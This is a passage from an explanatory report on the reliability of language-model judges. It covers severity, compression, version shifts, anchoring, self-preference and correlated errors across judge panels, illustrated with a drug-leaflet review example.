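Severity matters less when the company only wants to rank its leaflets. If one judge reads all 1,000, its severity lowers every grade equally and the order stays the same. In the invented example, this raises the reliability of a single review from 0.50 to 0.67, or 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2). The company loses this advantage if it divides the leaflets among several judges, because a good leaflet sent to a harsh judge may rank below a mediocre one sent to a lenient judge. Severity also matters in a pipeline with a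 pass mark, even with only one judge, because passing depends on the absolute grade.

Rankings can also differ greatly between judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. The comparisons involved nine systems, which Han and Kim ranked by each judge's verdicts and again by the human votes. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

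| Judge | Pairs of systems in the opposite order to the human ranking, out of 36 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 0.17 |

The two judges closest to the human ranking were both small, inexpensive models. Their preferences were closer to those of Arena voters than the larger models' preferences were, but this does not make their verdicts more correct.

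A company without human votes might accept a conclusion only if a second provider's judge reaches it too. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human preference on 22 pairs and missed the same one, so requiring both to agree gained nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna kept those seven and removed all but one of the wrong conclusions, but it left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Someone who saw only the judges' verdicts could not have told whether requiring agreement was filtering out a poor judge's errors or adding nothing.

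Individual verdicts matched the human votes less closely than the rankings did. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged the same comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. The judges were not necessarily wrong in the other 39.4%, because each comparison had just one voter and some voters have unusual preferences.

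### Compression toward the middle

Some judges avoid the ends of the scale, so they overrate the worst texts and underrate the best. This habit is called *compression* or central tendency.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' scores with human scores on a screening test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained person scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Models from three companies scored 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. They tended to give a 1 to drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to drawings that people had scored 5.

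The rate of agreement within one point did not reveal the compression in GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best image model that the researchers had trained on human-scored clocks (91%). But GPT-5's average error was larger, at 0.67 points against 0.52. Neither showing it 30 example drawings, five for each score, nor taking the clinical terms out of the instructions removed the compression.

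Errors in the human scores can make compression look worse than it is. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the human rater overrated, so even a perfect judge would score that group lower on average, an effect called regression to the mean. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper bounds because regression to the mean can inflate them.

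The English essays allowed a better test because each had two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors should be unrelated to the grouping. All eleven judges compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth the typical judge exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all of the clock result either, because the trained image models used the ends of the scale about as often as the human scorers did.

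For the drug company, compression would turn some As into Bs and some Ds into Cs. The first change is harmless, since both grades pass, but the second would lead the company to send hopeless leaflets back for revision instead of discarding them. Adding a fixed number of points to every grade would not help, because compression lowers high grades and raises low ones. Compression can also raise exact agreement between judges, because they match by chance more often when most leaflets get the same grade.

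### Replacing the judge

A new version of a judge may grade differently from the old one, even if the provider calls it an upgrade. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer judges are harsher. They scored proposals for machine-learning research with three open models and the next version of each, then selected the top 30% by each version's scores.

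| Change of judge | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher by 0.45 standard deviations | 59% |

Two of the new versions were more lenient on these proposals, and none was clearly harsher. Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have occurred even if the same version had scored the proposals twice, because the judges ran at temperature 0.6.

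The third new version, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% could have scored higher, so most places in its top 30% depended on how the researchers broke ties. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its scores no longer usefully reflected such differences. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

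Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- If only the average has moved, the company can add or subtract points.
- If the order of the texts has changed, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ones, and the new judge has to grade the texts again.
- If the scores have bunched together, the company should not use the new judge for that task.

They propose checking for all three by having both versions score a fixed set of texts, which takes about 200 requests. The set should resemble the texts the judge will grade. On a specially constructed set, Gemma 4 looked clearly harsher than Gemma 3, but the difference was much smaller on ordinary proposals.

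Hosted models show the same unpredictability. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and the newer one gave lower scores in three pairs and higher scores in two. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered the average essay score by 133 points. If a school had made that switch between two terms, its pupils' writing would have seemed to get much worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

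Newer judges are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Of 18 comparisons between one model and the next in its series, only two showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. Both gains were between the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and the next, which has 4 billion. No judge was the most accurate on all four of the study's datasets, so a company should test a new judge on its own kind of text.

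### Clearer instructions

Judges may disagree because the *rubric*, the written criteria for grading, is ambiguous. Suppose the leaflet rubric asks for "complete and clear" information on side effects. One judge might look for a full list and another for plain language. Rewriting the criterion to ask for a full list would bring their grades closer together. But if the pharmacists who wrote the original rubric cared mainly about plain language, the judges would agree on the wrong reading.

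Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rubrics make judges agree more with people as well as with each other. They split each rubric into clauses and found those on which five judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those clauses using the judges' explanations and, where available, examples of texts that all the judges had passed or failed. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim used human grades only in the final comparison.

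These are the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts had graded:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts showed no comparable gain. It changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which leaves open a small improvement or a slightly larger decline.

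The procedure had little effect on two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogues, so the positive result comes from a single dataset. The rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the medical items, which would have diluted any benefit there. The model that rewrote the clauses and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the rewrites may have used wording that those judges were especially likely to interpret the same way.

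The experiment shows why convergence is weak evidence of correctness. When judges settle on one reading of a rubric, they come to share reactions that used to differ, and the reliability coefficient then includes the shared reaction as part of text quality, whether or not the reading is right. Agreement could rise after a rewrite because the rubric is better or because the judges all misunderstand it in the same way. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human grades, or the original instructions to the human graders, to decide what the clauses should mean.

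### How far human reviewers converge

Human experts also disagree a great deal. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had separate committees review the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second as the conference's programme chairs in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They sent a random 10% of submissions to two committees each, neither of which knew that another copy existed.

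| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021, the committees reached the same decision on 77% of the papers. Each accepted only about 23%, so random decisions at that rate would have matched 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.35. Each committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if the decisions had been random.

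The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These choices were barely more consistent than chance, though they also depended on how much a paper would interest a broad audience.

After the 2021 experiment, the organisers asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline. Other cases involved real disagreement about a paper's value, or a serious problem that only one committee had found, such as an incorrect proof.

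Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in the 2014 review scores into parts much like those in the leaflet example. The paper accounted for 1.28, the reviewer's severity for 0.24, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper for 1.27. The last figure includes any run noise, because each reviewer scored a paper only once. Severity made up about 9% of the total, and personal opinion made up almost half.

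After a correction for severity, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55. Differences between submissions account for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, of the remaining variance, and the paper treats the two numbers as consistent. However, 0.50 is the correlation the model predicts between two individual reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, it predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3), or 0.75, so the committees agreed considerably less than the model implies.

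Discussion within each committee might explain part of the gap. If reviewers persuade one another, the model counts their common opinion as the paper's quality, even though the other committee may not share it. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes this problem in a similar model of scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With four reviewers per paper, Huang's model predicted that two committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers. The corresponding figure from NeurIPS 2021 was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

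Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores predicted a paper's influence. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at picking out the best ones. They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Since some wrong decisions are inevitable, they see an advantage in errors that vary, because a consistent error could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

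## What a fresh session does and does not make independent

The two NeurIPS committees worked separately but read the same papers under the same conference rules. Two reviews by a language model can share more than that, and opening a new session for the second removes only some of what they share.

| What two reviews can share | Example from the leaflets | Does a new session remove it? |
|---|---|---|
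| Conversation history | The discussion that led to the draft | Yes |
| Earlier reviews | A grade of C from the first judge | Yes, unless the pipeline copies it into the new prompt |
| Instructions and rubric | The same definition of "complete" | No |
| Source material | The approved information for the medicine | No |
| Model weights | The same model reads the leaflet both times | No |
| Training data | Two models learned from the same web pages | No |

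The company could also switch to another model, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that two models may agree because they have similar training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that different models' errors are correlated.

### Earlier verdicts

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in eight judges, most of them older or small models. Each judge scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

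Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. On one text, GPT-4.1 reacted about equally to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so the mention of a failed attempt may matter more than the number. But on another text, lower earlier scores led to lower new ones.

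Earlier labels had a similar effect on real data. GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for prohibited content, including 222 that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of these when it saw only the message, but 11% when it also saw the wrong label. On another 219 messages, an invented wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. An instruction to disregard the earlier verdict prevented this loss, but did not reduce the drop in scores in a separate test on one text. The direct remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

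A real earlier review would contain more information than a random score, and a judge that reads it might sometimes grade more accurately. But the judge's grade would no longer be an independent second opinion. In a pipeline with revisions, the earlier grade also applies to an older draft.

Judges can react to other people's opinions in opposite ways. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate answers to factual questions with and without responses from six simulated people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to raise its ratings when the simulated people were right and lower them when they were wrong. Four other judges did the reverse, and one barely changed, so no single correction could work for all six. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge rate the answer blind first, then report whether the extra material changes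 its rating. This would produce both an independent grade and an informed one.

### The self-correction blind spot

The conversation history also shows a model which words are its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models identical errors in two places. In one condition, the error stood in the model's own unfinished answer and the model continued writing. In the other, it stood in the user's message and the model replied. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

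blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

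These models could often correct the errors but did not. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Models trained to reason at length, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

A fresh review presents the draft as outside text, so it should avoid this problem, but the gain is likely to be much smaller than 64.5%. Tsui planted the errors, and some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui put the models' real errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to solve the other problems correctly. Tsui also didn't ask the models to check their unfinished answers. A same-session review begins with such a request, which may itself prompt some corrections.

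### The Cross-Context Review experiment

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly compared fresh and same-session reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five *seeded errors*, faults planted to test whether reviewers find them, for 150 in total. The five were a wrong fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to its intended setting, a passage that readers could misinterpret, and an omission. For example, one program for counting business days counted Saturdays as working days.

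The same model reviewed every text under four conditions, with three runs of each, for a total of 360 reviews. A program then matched the reported faults to the seeded errors by location and wording. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that match a seeded error, and *recall* is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

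F1 is high only when both are high. A reviewer that reports hundreds of faults may find every seeded error, but its precision, and therefore its F1, will be poor. These are the results in the corrected second version of the paper:

| Review | What the reviewer saw besides the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | Nothing from production | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review in the same session | Production history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
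| New session with the original prompt | The prompt that produced the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | Production history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each text and then averaged the scores, so the last column differs slightly from the F1 computed from average precision and recall.

The fresh review did significantly better than the second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than the new session with the original prompt (p = 0.057) or the single same-session review (p = 0.26). Reviews in all four conditions missed more than 70% of the seeded errors, although the matching program may have failed to match some correct findings.

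The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh review beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only the first run, in which the fresh review did unusually well:

| F1 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Single review in the same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded (19.4%) |
| New session with the original prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
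| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song could not verify the records of one run, so excluded it. The software had transcribed the reviews into result files without keeping the model's original output. In the excluded run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created those files, so they may not have come from real reviews. Excluding the run changed the conclusions, because the fresh review would have been significantly ahead in all three comparisons if it had been included. Song describes the other runs as unverified too.

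Even the surviving result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The fresh review led the second same-session review by 18.5 points in the first run and 2.5 in the second, and did not lead in the third. The fresh reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have made its findings harder to match with the Korean descriptions of the errors. The experiment gives some support for using a new session when a pipeline needs a second review, but it does not show that a fresh review beats a single same-session review.

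### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. A new session does not remove the model's stylistic preferences. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng) reports that leading judges can distinguish their own outputs from others' even without labels.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may rate its own answers highly on merit. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers. Each of the 20 then judged pairs made up of one of its own answers and another model's answer with nearly the same score. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The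 researchers subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a given answer when it had written neither.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably less biased. The bias shrank by 31.5% on average when the biased judges picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the winner.

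The baseline cannot fully separate self-preference from a general preference for certain kinds of answer. A judge that rates long answers highly and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it does not recognise them. This makes little difference to the drug company, because either way a model may grade its own leaflets too generously.

Newer models also differ in whether they favor or penalize texts from their own family. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three models write 90 texts and grade them all from 0 to 10, with no label naming the writer. After allowing for each judge's severity and each writer's general quality, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded its own family's texts 0.28 points too low.

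The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two competing models. Switching panels changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. The company could reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different family than its generator.

### Labels that name the writer

A statement about who wrote a text can change its grade even when the statement is false. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

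Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, which most judges rated highly. The average self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, and left out two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. This does not rule out self-preference in ordinary prose, where a judge can respond to style.

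The researchers then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the second, whichever model had actually made the selection. In another test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

Filenames can have the same kind of effect. In another experiment, Popov gave the three judges four human-written documents under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Chen". Average scores mostly differed by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 between filenames, but the difference reached 0.85 on a single document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under a Claude filename than under a rival's, but it scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. The company should therefore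 use neutral filenames and avoid phrases such as "your draft" in the review prompt.

### Withholding the brief

Hiding all production material from a reviewer can be a mistake. A reviewer who has not seen the *brief* (the requirements and source material the generator had to follow) may be unable to tell when the text departs from it, although seeing it might anchor the reviewer to the writer's intentions.

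Song's experiment could not settle this question. The reviews that included the original prompt scored slightly worse, but not significantly. Reviewers could also spot many of the seeded errors without the prompt, such as a Saturday treated as a business day.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested errors that do depend on outside information. In one example, an assistant told a user that the retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it noticed the error when it also saw the passages.

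The same was true across a large set of claims with known labels. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a better judge did not make up for the missing source.

Feedback from such a judge can also make a text worse. In a test on following instructions, a model's answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. The drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and most deployed judges would see at least the request.

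Kumar and colleagues also separated the effects of different parts of the brief. The source helped the judge find more errors, and the requirements reduced false alarms, while the user's question helped with neither. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. But when the judge of a news summary saw a correct sample summary alongside the source article, most of the precision gained from the source disappeared. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the sample as errors.

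The company's reviewer should therefore see the leaflet, the requirements and the relevant approved information, but not the drafting conversation, earlier grades or the writer's name. Sharing the approved information makes reviewers less independent in one sense, but withholding it can make their errors more alike. Suppose a leaflet gives the maximum dose as six tablets a day, and the approved information says four. Reviewers who don't have that information are all likely to miss the error, however many sessions the company opens, while one careful reviewer who has it may catch it. But if the approved information gives the wrong dose, every reviewer who relies on it is likely to pass a leaflet that repeats it.

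## How much independent information a panel of judges carries

Suppose the drug company replaces its single judge with nine different models and sends out a leaflet when at least five of them pass it. How much more evidence nine verdicts provide than one depends on how often the judges go wrong on the same leaflets.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

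| Independent judges | Majority right, p = 0.7 | Majority right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

As with repeated runs of one judge, voting helps only on texts that the judges usually get right. If each judge notices a wrong dose in a table 20% of the time, a majority of nine will notice it only 2% of the time.

Judges are independent if, once the correct verdict is fixed, knowing that one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Good judges can meet this condition and still often agree, because they respond to the same real faults. At the opposite extreme, nine judges that always err together are no better than one.

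### The effective number of judges

Most panels fall between these extremes. The *effective number of judges* is the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel.

To derive it, score each judge's error on a leaflet as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Suppose that these errors have variance σ² for every judge, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A panel of k judges has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rσ². Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k²:

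variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of independent judges equals the actual number, k, if r is 0, and equals 1 if r is 1. For nine judges with r = 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the panel grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r, here about 2.6.

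| Judges, with r = 0.391 | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

If two judges are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 leaflets, both would be wrong on about 90 if their errors were independent, but on about 172 if their errors had a correlation of 0.391.

The formula describes how much an average varies, so it does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Like the reliability coefficient, it does not account for an error that every judge makes on every leaflet.

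### A panel of nine models

The figure of 0.391 comes from Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for what had happened between two events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

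Kohli also used a simulation to predict how the same judges would do if they erred independently. It drew each judge's vote independently, 10,000 times per item, based on how often that judge confused one label with another. These rates were calculated separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A further test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

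| | MNLI (main dataset) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of panel majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

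All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority label was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

Panels of five judges had an average effective number of 1.96, or 90% of the figure for all nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points but slightly lowered the effective number. This can happen because a judge whose errors differ from the others' adds independence even if it makes too many errors.

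### Hard items and doubtful labels

Some of the 51 shared errors may not be errors. On 22 of those items, no label was chosen by more than half the people. If 45% of people choose one label and 40% choose another, a panel that picks the second has hardly made a mistake.

However, ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

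People's labels are correlated too. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels for each item from that item's human answers, and the panels' effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8. The draws for each item were independent, so the correlation came entirely from the items, because an ambiguous item makes everyone more likely to depart from the most common label. A fair benchmark for the nine models is therefore about four to six rather than nine, and they still fall well short of it.

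The 94% prediction depends on how well the simulation captures difficulty. When Kohli divided the items into ten levels of human disagreement instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, up from 6.8%. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every model, and this method would count them as evidence of correlated errors. The distinction between difficulty and correlated errors matters little to the drug company, because a fault that is hard for every judge to see will reach patients either way.

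Two other limits matter more for a company that reviews leaflets. The models chose one of two or three labels, which is much simpler than grading a long text, and all nine are older than the best judges now available.

### Newer models and graded text

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the test on the same three collections of human labels with 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

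| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Accuracy of average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy of panel majority | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |

The newer panel had more than three times as many judges as the nine-judge panel but carried slightly less independent information. By the formula, the average correlation between its judges' errors was 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the smaller panel. The newer panel included several models from most providers, which may explain part of the increase.

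The effective number also depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. Li and colleagues compared the split of the judges' votes with the split of human opinion on each item. By this measure, all 32 judges together were about as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

Correlated errors also occur outside these datasets. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

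Models from the same company matched more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after adjustment for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel more accurate but less independent.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to grading a leaflet. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.65, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 1.5 independent judges. That limit may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against their own ratings, and any mistake in those would count as an error by every model.

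*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best evidence on graded text from recent models. The study tested three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on material that included essays, dialogues and long answers. It also tested Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of grades and reports its confidence but writes no explanation. Because Jev works so differently, one might expect it to make different mistakes.

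The four judges mostly made the same errors. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, they agreed more with each other than with the human grades. On learner essays, for example, average kappa, with mismatches weighted by their squared distance, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 errors on each set that Jev was most confident about, 84 in all. The other three judges repeated Jev's wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about 50%, allowing for how often each judge usually gives that grade. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 95% of theirs.

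The human raters disagreed about many of the texts on which Jev made these confident errors, so some of its grades may have been defensible. The pattern was weaker but still clear across all of Jev's errors, with a rate of repetition 9 to 34 percentage points above the baseline. A panel that took the middle verdict never clearly beat its most accurate member.

### The average judge and the best judge

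These results seem to conflict with an influential argument for panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) into a panel called PoLL. On three sets of questions, each judge decided whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer. On a fourth task, the researchers used the judges' scores to rank chatbots and compared that ranking with one based on human votes.

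| Agreement with people | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

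The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tasks and cost less than a seventh as much to run. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

Verga and colleagues list results for every member of their panel, and the panel beat its best member on three of the four tasks, though by only 0.014 and 0.004 on two of them. These results don't support Kohli's explanation for the conflict, which is that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge and not the best.

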